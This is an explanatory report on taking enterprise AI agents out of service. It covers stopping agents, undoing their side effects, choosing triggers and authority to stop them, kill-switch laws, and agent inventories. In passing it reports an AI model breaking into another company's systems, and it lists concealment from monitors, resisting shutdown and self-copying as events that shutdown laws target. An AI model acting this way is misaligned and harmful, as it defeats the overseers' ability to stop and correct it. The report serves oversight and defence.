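# Decommissioning AI agents: stopping them, undoing their changes and retiring their behaviours

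## What it means to take an AI agent out of service

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code, process invoices and update records. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports that KPMG put adoption at 53% among US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

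An organisation eventually takes an agent out of service, perhaps because a better one has replaced it, the project has ended, or the agent has started doing damage. Switching the agent off leaves the emails it sent in people's inboxes and the settings it changed in place, and its access tokens keep working until they expire or someone cancels them. Decommissioning therefore means stopping the agent, undoing any changes that should not stand, and retiring it by removing its access, keeping its history and making sure nothing can start it again.

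Most organisations seem to have no procedure for taking agents out of service. A survey published in April by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, found that only 21% of respondents had a formal decommissioning process and just 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

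### The parts of an agent

Unlike an ordinary program, which follows a script, an agent works in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is complete or it needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four components of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. Anyone dismantling an agent needs a longer list that includes credentials, memory, schedules and sub-agents, because each of these can remain after the other parts are removed.

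For example, a firm that sells invoicing software might use an AI agent to handle customer support tickets. A customer writes that her invoices show the wrong currency. The agent looks up her account, changes the currency setting, emails her to say so and closes the ticket.

The model reads the ticket and chooses each next action. The firm probably rents the model from a developer that serves it to many other customers, so retiring the agent does not retire the model. The harness is the software that passes the ticket and the firm's instructions to the model, then executes the actions the model chooses. The meaning of "harness" varies, even within Anthropic. *Trustworthy agents in practice* restricts it to instructions and guardrails, while *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes the loop, the tools and the management of what the model sees. The wider sense is more useful here because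 an engineer asked to turn the agent off usually shuts down the harness.

The agent's tools are the helpdesk, the mail system and the administration panel for customer accounts. Each request to one of them, such as "close this ticket" or "send this email", is a tool call. To make these calls, the agent needs credentials, the keys, tokens or accounts that let it act in another system.

The support agent might also keep notes from one ticket to the next, such as that a certain customer prefers replies in German. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that retain information between tasks, argues that this kind of memory is only a fraction of what persists. It also counts open commitments, permissions, credentials and the conditions that trigger the agent as durable state, and notes that a stored credential can grant access long after the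 user meant it to lapse.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* calls those starting conditions triggers. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with five other cyber-security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. One trigger for the support agent is the arrival of a ticket. Another might be a job in the firm's scheduler that starts the agent every Thursday. Some agents also create sub-agents to do part of the task, and the agencies warn that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation.

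In the agencies' example of a design failure, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a support agent without reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Shutting down only the support agent at that point would leave the attacker inside the other two.

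All these parts produce side effects. A side effect is a change that a tool call leaves in a system or in what people know, such as a closed ticket, a new currency setting, or a customer's belief that her problem is solved. The agent's account of its side effects can be wrong. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery by agents, separates what a tool returns to the agent from what the tool changes outside the agent, because the two can differ. For example, a mail server may send an email while the network drops the confirmation. The agent sees an error and sends the email again, so the customer receives two copies.

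### Why finishing one task leaves the others open

Suppose someone makes a mistake while editing the support agent's instructions on a Friday evening, and the agent starts treating every complaint about late payments as resolved. By Monday it has closed 300 tickets, emailed 300 customers to say their problem is fixed, and switched off payment reminders in 40 accounts.

An engineer shuts down the harness on Monday morning. The agent takes no further action, but the tickets are still closed, the reminders are still off and the customers are still misinformed. The mail token also still works. If the agent had scheduled a satisfaction survey for Thursday, 300 customers will receive it. Even the stop may be incomplete, since cancelling credentials and ending a running session are separate steps. Some organisations can cancel credentials at once but need longer to end a session, according to Help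 Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a survey by the security vendor Delinea.

Starting by undoing the agent's changes is worse, because reopening a ticket triggers the agent to close it again. If staff turn the agent off first, they may manage to repair all 300 tickets and all 40 accounts, but the firm will still have an idle agent with working access to its mail system.

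Now suppose the firm skips the repair and retires the agent by deleting it from the dashboard and cancelling its credentials. The agent can no longer act, but 40 customers are still without payment reminders. If the firm deleted the agent's logs too, it may have lost the only list of those customers.

One vendor's data suggest that idle agents are common. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) covers a report by Arrakis Security on thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days. That figure includes agents that run only once a quarter as well as abandoned ones, so the 44% that had not run in 180 days is a better estimate of neglect. The dormant agents were idle but had not been retired, and about a quarter of them could still be started from outside the organisation through an unsigned webhook, a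 web address that starts the agent without checking who sent the request.

### Planned or urgent, paused or closed

A planned retirement and an emergency stop involve much the same steps in a different order. In a planned retirement, the firm first works out what the agent does and who relies on it. Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix told IT Brew that he audits an agent's last 60 days of activity before touching it, to check whether it has been doing what its owners assume, and identifies who would notice its absence. In an emergency, the firm stops the agent first and finds out afterwards what depended on it. Stopping it this quickly will break some things, so somebody must have the authority to decide whether that is acceptable.

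A temporary pause keeps the agent's configuration intact so that it can resume, while a permanent closure removes the means of resuming. Emergency stops often turn out to be pauses, and a careful planned retirement may begin with one. Bourgault advises companies to deactivate the agent without fully removing it, archive its prompts and guardrails, and be ready to bring it back. In the same article, Will Pocknell of the integrator Insight describes the goal as cleaning up until it is "almost as if the agent never existed". The two pieces of advice conflict if taken literally, but a company can reconcile them by keeping the archive and removing the agent's access. Bourgault's version still carries a risk that Pocknell's doesn't, because a pause that nobody ends can leave the company with a dormant agent whose credentials still work.

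The word "rollback" causes confusion because it can mean either restoring an earlier version of an agent or undoing what the agent did. A vendor that offers "rollback" may mean only the first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a rollback mechanism that returns a system to "known-good agent behaviours" when the agent becomes unpredictable. For the invoicing firm, that would mean restoring Thursday's instructions, which is sensible but would not reopen any tickets.

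### How far the familiar comparisons go

Bourgault calls shutting down an agent another change-management exercise, with a rollback plan, an audit trail and a check on dependencies. This is right for the agent's accounts, integrations and stored data, and an IT department that can retire an old email server already knows most of the steps.

The comparison with an email server fails when the firm needs to know what the agent did while it ran. An email server performs the functions in its manual, whereas an agent chooses its actions case by case. The agencies note that an agent may act differently even on prompts that look identical, because the model's output and the information around it both vary. The firm therefore needs a record made at the time to find out which 40 accounts changed, since it can't work this out by reading the configuration or running the agent again.

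The other usual comparison is with an employee who leaves. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), a vendor's commentary, lists the steps: IT revokes the logins, a manager reassigns the open work, and HR keeps the files in case someone challenges a decision years later. This is a better checklist than the software comparison offers, because it covers unfinished work and accountability for past decisions. It also covers duties that nobody assigned. In the commentary's hypothetical example, an agent happens to keep a customer record current, and a renewal system reads that record every Monday. If the agent is deleted, a renewal quote goes out some weeks later with stale data.

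An employee normally has their own account, but an agent may share a token with two other automations, and then nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent and which to the automations still running. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes how agents may also inherit their creator's permissions and remain active after that person has changed jobs. Investigators can also ask an employee what happened. SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* describes agents built for a single task that terminate themselves before anyone suspects a problem; investigators then have only the evidence the organisation kept while the agent was running.

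Employee offboarding is not a very reliable model for taking agents out of service. IT Brew's *What to remember when offboarding an employee* cites an Augmentt report that 44% of former employees could still log in to company systems after they had left. A firm that uses its staff checklist for agents may repeat that failure.

### Restoration and compensation

Undoing a side effect can mean restoration or compensation. Restoration returns a system to the exact state it had before the action. For example, if the agent switched off payment reminders in an account, someone switches them back on. Compensation is a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. If the agent emailed a customer that her problem was fixed, the firm sends a correction, though she has already read the first email.

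Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. The organisation must have recorded the full prior state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever undoes the action must already have the power to write that state back without another person's intervention. Finally, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

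The reminders show how demanding the last requirement is. Switching them back on an hour later, before any was due, restores the account. If that happens only after the weekend, the setting is restored, but some of the customer's clients never got a reminder and have not paid. The firm then also has to compensate for the missed reminders, perhaps by sending them late with an apology. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of deleting a public message, which removes the text, though its readers still know what it said. Similarly, if the support agent had emailed one customer's invoices to another, no correction or refund would make the recipient forget them.

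Restoration can also cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi warn that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase what a colleague has written in it since. Suppose one of the 40 customers corrected her tax number on the same settings page on Sunday. A technician who restores Friday's copy of the whole page would bring back the reminders but lose the corrected tax number. Checking that the page looks as it did before the agent changed it is therefore a poor test of success.

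Compensation is a weaker standard because somebody has to accept the difference that remains. A customer whose refund takes three days gets her money back but goes without it in the meantime, and she may or may not consider that good enough. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat the existence of a refund or delete function as proof that an action's consequences are limited. They base a five-level scale of reversibility on these distinctions.

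### How little research covers recovery

In the best available count, Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages of an agent's life that each one addresses. Of these, 269 address retrieving stored information and 200 address writing it. Only 27, about 6%, expose any mechanism for rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires.

Ding and colleagues started their corpus with 97 works, made up of recent surveys of agent memory and the works most closely related to them, and expanded it through fifteen rounds of searching, mainly over papers from 2023 to mid-2026. They devoted eight of those rounds, which added 171 works, to rollback, deletion, authority and related subjects because they expected these to be scarce. The 6% therefore cannot be used to estimate the share in the whole field, but the scarcity is more believable because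 searches that targeted rollback still found so little of it. Relevant work may exist under terms that no query contained.

The count of 27 is uncertain. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, and the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either marked as rollback. Ding and colleagues ask readers to allow a margin of several works. Even with a much larger error, the count would still be far below 269.

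A bigger problem for anyone facing 300 wrongly closed tickets is that the count combines reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect already committed in an outside system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues give no separate figures, though they say the last kind is rarer than the total suggests. Because the corpus consists of research, it also can't show how many commercial products have a working undo button, or how well those buttons work.

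Some existing work makes assumptions that don't hold during decommissioning. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has the agent that caused the harm plan a sequence of actions from the harmful state to a safe one, and assumes that a classifier is available to label which states are harmful. After an emergency stop, that agent is no longer running, and its owner may not want to trust it with the repairs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) is closer to what a decommissioner needs. It pairs actions with compensating actions in advance, logs events, and works backwards through the log, without relying on the model to figure out how to recover.

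## Deciding to stop an agent: triggers, authority and legal duties

Before anyone can repair the invoicing firm's 300 tickets, someone has to notice the fault and decide how much of the agent to switch off. Switching off everything may hurt customers who rely on the parts that still work, but waiting also does harm. In the example, the agent wrongly closed about five more tickets every hour of the weekend.

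### From restricting a tool to retiring the agent

The mildest intervention is to take away some of the agent's tools. The firm could withdraw the agent's permission to close tickets and change account settings, but still let it look up accounts and draft replies. This is quick and easy to reverse, and it suits a fault confined to one kind of action. Choosing the right tool is difficult, though. If the firm blocks ticket closures but leaves the mail system connected, customers will keep getting emails saying their problem is fixed.

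The firm could instead require approval, so that the agent proposes each action and a person accepts or rejects it. This works when the agent is useful but sometimes wrong. One employee can review five tickets an hour, but at 500 an hour that employee will probably start approving them unread. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it.

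A pause is the best choice when nobody yet knows what is wrong, because it limits the damage without destroying evidence. But tickets pile up in the meantime, and someone has to take responsibility for the pause and set its end date.

Returning to a known-good version, an earlier configuration that someone tested and accepted, makes sense when the fault followed a recent change. Restoring Thursday's instructions would probably fix the support agent. It would not help if the developer had changed the underlying model on Friday. It also might not help if the agent had saved notes over the weekend saying that late-payment complaints need no action, because the restored agent would read those notes.

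A stop ends the agent's running work and cancels its access, so restarting it requires a new decision and new credentials. It is the right response when an attacker may control the agent, or when the agent is acting outside its authority and the extent of the damage is unknown. Retirement makes the stop permanent and suits an agent that no longer has a purpose or an owner. It is rarely urgent, because cancelling access has already removed most of the danger and investigators will want the configuration before the agent is retired.

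The firm can also combine these interventions. On Monday morning it might pause the agent, restore Thursday's instructions, and then let the agent resume with a person approving every ticket closure for a week.

### Choosing triggers

A trigger for intervention should be measurable by software. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests passing an agent's tool calls through a gateway and looking for spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials.

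These signals work well for detecting an intruder or an agent stuck in a loop. None of them would have detected the invoicing firm's fault, because the agent handled its normal number of tickets, read the normal records and stayed within its permissions.

A trigger for that kind of fault has to measure outcomes. Suppose the agent normally closes 40% of late-payment complaints and passes the rest to staff. If the complaints are independent, the chance that it closes ten in a row is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. A rule that pauses the agent after ten consecutive closures would have acted two hours into the weekend, leaving ten tickets to repair instead of 300. With 300 complaints per weekend, an agent working normally would set off the rule by chance on roughly one weekend in 50. False alarms would be more frequent if similar complaints arrived together, for example after a bank outage that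 has since ended.

A daily cap would have limited the other damage. If the agent had been able to switch off payment reminders in at most five accounts a day, it could not have reached 40 by Monday.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be genuine and on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *D* the damage a faulty agent would do while somebody investigates, and *F* the cost of pausing a healthy agent for the same period. Pausing is cheaper on average when

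*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*D* + *F*).

Suppose an investigation takes an hour, a wrongly closed ticket costs £20 to fix and a delayed ticket costs £2. At five tickets an hour, *D* is £100 and *F* is £10. The firm should then pause the agent whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds about 9%, so it should pause even if nine in ten alarms are false.

The answer changes when people depend on the agent from minute to minute. If a hospital uses an agent to pass urgent test results to doctors, a false alarm could delay treatment, and *F* may be larger than *D*. The hospital would then want a milder intervention or a person ready to take over. The formula also omits the effect of repeated false alarms on staff, who may stop investigating them properly. And *D* is hard to estimate when the damage is permanent, as with misdirected invoices.

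Each intervention has its own *F*, so using one threshold for all of them is a mistake. Removing the permission to close tickets does the firm very little harm, so software can do it automatically on weak evidence. Cancelling all the agent's credentials may break other automations that share them, so it should require stronger evidence or a human decision.

### Who should be able to stop it

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to shut down AI embedded in business software. Suppose the invoicing firm had bought its support agent as a service. The model's developer could refuse to process the agent's requests. The vendor would run the harness and could end the agent's sessions. The firm would control the helpdesk, the mail system and the customer accounts, and could block the agent's access to all three.

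The customer should have the primary authority to stop an agent. It is likely to see the damage first, it answers to the people affected, and it can cut off access to its own systems without anyone's permission. But it can't end a session on the vendor's servers, so the contract should require the vendor to do that on request within a stated time, including at weekends. The vendor also needs the power to act alone when it finds a fault affecting many customers, with a duty to tell them at once. Withdrawing a model stops every agent built on it, so the developer should do this only as a last resort, when the fault is in the model itself or when neither the vendor nor the customer responds.

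Anyone on the firm's support desk should be able to pause the agent on a Saturday without fear of blame if it turns out to be a false alarm, but only someone who understands the cause of the fault should be able to restart it.

The authority to stop an agent is of little use without a mechanism that works. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The company has a commercial interest in data security, and some of the 79% may have a mechanism they have never tried, though an untested mechanism is still risky to rely on during an incident.

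### What the six cyber agencies recommend

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supports automating the milder interventions. It recommends protocols that "automatically restrict agent permissions when unexpected behaviour emerges", monitoring that can trigger a pause, and default settings that make an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

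The agencies recommend versioning alongside rollback to known-good behaviour, since an organisation can only return to a configuration it has saved. They also tell organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent. "Compromise" suggests an attacker, but the tests should also cover an organisation's own mistakes, such as the careless edit that harmed the invoicing firm.

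They conclude that resilience, reversibility and containment of risk should take priority over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. A firm that follows this advice will accept a slower agent. For example, it might hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that staff can cancel them.

The guidance is advisory and gives no numerical thresholds for these measures. It has sections on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents but none on retiring them. A few of its recommendations would still help with retirement. It advises organisations to regularly compare their registry of agents with the agents actually running, which would expose any that somebody forgot to shut down, and to use credentials that expire when a job ends.

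### Duties under existing frameworks and law

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both retiring AI systems and deciding to stop them. GOVERN 1.7 calls for processes for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", in a way that does not increase risk. MANAGE 2.4, on the decision to stop, calls for working mechanisms, with assigned and understood responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The framework is voluntary, and neither item specifies how to do the work. The items are mainly useful in audits, as a basis for checking who is responsible for deactivating an agent and whether that person knows it.

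The relevant binding duties in the EU AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but the invoicing firm's support agent probably would not.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing a system must be able to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Stopping an agent halfway through a payment might not leave it in a safe state.

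Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

Article 26 requires those organisations, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present such a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The provider therefore supplies the means of stopping the system and the deployer chooses who uses it, much as under the contract described above.

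None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Corrective action under Article 20 will then concern the system itself, so recalling an agent that wrongly rejected 300 job applicants would not by itself reopen their applications.

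### The American bills

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. The draft dated 13 July covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions annually.

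These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider a graduated scheme that begins with slowing the model or disabling one capability. The scheme could also move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

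Once the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage from unintended conduct would qualify. Some events that harmed nobody would also qualify, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

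A company under such an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users and confirm compliance. The draft does not require anyone to reverse what the system did. It also would not cover the invoicing firm, except as a customer that might lose the model it uses.

The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses that firm's problem more directly. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the 9 September bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

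Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the US and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). One objection defeats such a request, so the Senate has not voted on the bill's merits. Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September. Five days later, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

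### California's proposal

In November, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* still described a lack of federal AI rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants the state to fill the gap. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. His executive order of 18 September 2026 revisited that requirement but did not impose it. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

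UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes recommendations that would let the state halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. An order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

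California has not enacted any of this. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he leaves office. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if the matter reaches him.

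### Arguments over compulsory shutdown

Stopping an agent is currently a matter of company policy, and supporters of compulsory powers argue that an outside authority could act when the developer will not. According to a statement published by the Office of Ted Lieu, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it escapes human control. A company also has reasons to hesitate, since a shutdown costs it revenue and may send customers to a competitor. The concern became less hypothetical in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company.

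One objection to AI kill switches is that there is no single machine to switch off. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so turning off individual servers may not stop them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is in phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before switching it off. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet.

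This is a good argument against a universal switch, but H.R. 9917 would not create one. A developer that hosts its own model can stop serving it, or suspend one customer's account, without finding every device that uses it. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to his office, Ted Lieu has acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect them. An order to a developer might also fail to stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere. The powers would therefore reach most commercial agents built on the largest hosted models, but would be weakest in some of the cases that most worry their supporters.

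The other main objection is that a shutdown could harm people who depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that workflows could fail overnight, and that a switch triggered too readily could cause economic harm. Smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on a single model. Paul raised a related worry in the Senate when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Most would not under the thresholds in H.R. 9917, but their software could still stop working if it ran on a model that the government ordered offline.

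Supporters can reply that graduated measures would make a full shutdown rare, and that customers already face sudden interruptions. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department issued export controls in June that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. A business therefore needs a fallback whether or not Congress acts.

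That reply makes a persuasive case for a fallback but is too optimistic about how easily a small firm can arrange one. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the invoicing firm would have to test its support agent on the substitute in advance, or keep enough trained staff to answer the tickets by hand. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to first identify which critical processes use AI models, which providers those processes rely on, and what data and systems are connected to them.

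## Listing what the agent holds and what depends on it

A company needs an inventory for each of its agents, similar to the one Guccione advises for the AI models it relies on. It should list the agent's access, whatever can start it, any copies of it, and the people and systems that use its output. The company needs to compile this before an emergency, when the engineer who set up the invoicing firm's support agent, for example, may be on holiday, and shutting down the harness may erase the settings that show which keys the agent used. An attacker who has copied those keys can keep using them while the firm tries to identify them.

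*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners agree almost unanimously that companies need an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Those details are enough to find an agent and contact its owner, but not to cancel its access or warn the people who depend on it.

### Accounts, borrowed access and readable secrets

The agent's own accounts are usually the easiest items to find. Most appear in the company's identity provider, the system that manages company logins, or in the cloud account where the agent runs. Keys for outside tools may not appear in either place. For example, if someone created the support agent's helpdesk key on the helpdesk's settings page, only the helpdesk vendor's console will list it.

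A permission can also be set in the system that accepts a login rather than the one that issues it. Pocknell gave IT Brew the example of an agent with an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, that can also work in Google Cloud because a setting there allows access with Entra's tokens. An engineer who searches only Entra will miss that setting. The inventory should also list accounts separately from their keys, because an account that remains after its keys are gone may be able to obtain new ones. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise warns that revoking an agent's current credentials is not enough unless the company also removes the identity.

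Some agents act through a user's account. When the user clicks "Allow", the agent receives an OAuth token, a credential that lets it act in that account without the password. The company may never have bought or approved the agent, so nobody thinks to list it.

According to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), at least one employee at Vercel, a web infrastructure company, used a work Google account to sign up for an AI product from Context.ai and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer. An attacker who had broken into Context.ai appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems.

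Context.ai had already detected the break-in, hired investigators and closed the product's hosting environment when it learned that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens too, according to its *Security Update*. Closing a product's servers does not cancel the permissions that users granted in their own accounts. Context.ai's browser extension had a separate grant to read Google Drive files, so a user who removed one grant could have left the other in place. Google Workspace administrators can find connected apps in the console's API controls, as Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* describes.

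The attacker also gained access to Vercel environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) that were not marked as sensitive. Vercel told affected customers to replace their credentials immediately. Trend Micro notes a single customer's report that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key nine days before Vercel's public bulletin. A list of where each key was stored would help a customer in that position trace the leak.

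The inventory should therefore include every secret the agent could read, even those it never used. The support agent's server might hold a key to the firm's payment provider, put there for another program. Nobody would think of it as the agent's key, but the firm would have to replace it after a compromise. An engineer can look for such secrets in environment variables, the secrets manager from which programs fetch their keys, and the code repository. The search should cover the repository's history, because deleting a key from a file leaves it in older versions.

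### Sub-agents, triggers, copies and memory

Sub-agents are easy to miss because no employee fills in a form for them. The harness's logs should show when it started one, and the cloud account may show any separate processes or accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want delegations to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, which would let an engineer trace each sub-agent to its parent.

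Scheduled jobs can be in a server's scheduler, the cloud provider's scheduling service, the code repository's automation settings or the helpdesk. They often run under the name of the employee who created them, and a job name such as "thursday-sync" doesn't show that the job starts an agent.

Webhooks are recorded in the tool that sends them. The helpdesk's settings contain the address it sends new tickets to, but the agent's own configuration may not show which tools call it. The engineer has to search each connected tool for the agent's address.

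A queue stores messages until a program collects them, and the cloud account normally lists the queue's subscribers. If the firm pauses the agent but forgets the queue, messages accumulate. At five complaints an hour, a week's pause would leave 840 waiting. Someone who restarts the agent for a test could then set off hundreds of emails about problems staff have already dealt with.

Developers may also keep other copies of an agent, such as a test copy, an older version or a duplicate in another region. These turn up in secondary cloud accounts, in deployment files in the code repository and on developers' laptops. People miss them because they think of the agent as one thing. Even a test copy can do harm if a developer gave it the live mail token to save time.

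The agent's memory might be in a database, a folder of files or storage at the tool vendor, where the firm's own cloud account won't show it. Backups may contain further copies. The firm would have to search all of these places for any mistaken notes from the weekend.

### People and systems that rely on the agent

An engineer can find dependent systems by checking access logs to see which programs read the records that the agent writes. Bourgault told IT Brew that the asset-tracking tools IT departments already use can also help map an agent's connections. The code repository is worth searching too, because other agents may have the agent's address written directly into their code. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) lists this among the problems it attributes to companies without a registry.

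Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends analysing these dependencies before running any decommissioning procedure.

People who rely on the agent are harder to find, since a finance manager may read its weekly summary without logging in to anything. Mail logs will show who receives the summary, but someone still has to ask what they use it for. Bourgault's audit of the last 60 days is a good start, but it could miss a report that the auditors need once a quarter, so a hundred days would be safer.

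### Keeping and checking a registry

An agent registry keeps these inventories in one place, with an entry for each agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes recording every AI identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, access, associated systems and next review date. AWS's list includes dependencies and a lifecycle state, such as "pilot", "production" or "deprecated". Neither list includes triggers, copies or memory stores, so a company that adopts either should add these. When the company decommissions an agent, it can base the retirement record on the agent's entry.

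Some agents are missing from registries because they were added without a formal process. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* gives examples such as plugins, no-code workflows, optional features in existing software and quick scripts that gain access to several systems.

A vendor's registry can have gaps as well. According to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, the Entra admin centre shows only agents that have an Entra identity. Microsoft directs customers to another product, Agent 365, for the complete inventory. Even there, some older blueprints, which are templates for agent identities, may not appear until someone registers them.

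The six cyber agencies advise organisations to deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. This is a good rule because it gives people who build agents a reason to register them. It won't stop an agent that uses an employee's login, though, and an outside vendor may accept a valid key without checking the customer's registry.

The company has to reconcile the registry with its logs, which may not label agents clearly. Microsoft explains that the activity logs for Graph, the interface programs use to reach its services, record agents as either applications or users. An engineer has to match these logs with sign-in logs to tell which entries come from agents.

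### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a company's registry lists 40 agents with one identity each, and 100 days of logs show 46 active identities that appear to belong to agents. An engineer compares the lists and finds 33 identities on both, 13 active identities with no registry entry, and seven registered agents with no activity. The company has 20 discrepancies to explain, although the totals differ by only six.

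| What the engineer finds | Number | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Active but unregistered** | **13** | |
| Test copies of registered agents | 4 | Add them to the original agent's entry and remove any live keys |
| Agents that staff built without registering | 3 | Find an owner, then register or stop them |
| Sub-agents with their own identities | 2 | Record which agent created them |
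| Agents that the company thought it had retired | 2 | Disable them at once and review what they did |
| Ordinary scripts that look like agents in the logs | 2 | Record an owner and exclude them from the count |
| **Registered but apparently inactive** | **7** | |
| Idle agents with working credentials | 3 | Ask the owner for a reason to keep them, or retire them |
| Closed agents still on the list | 2 | Check that their credentials no longer work and correct the entry |
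| Agents working under another agent's key | 2 | Give each its own key |

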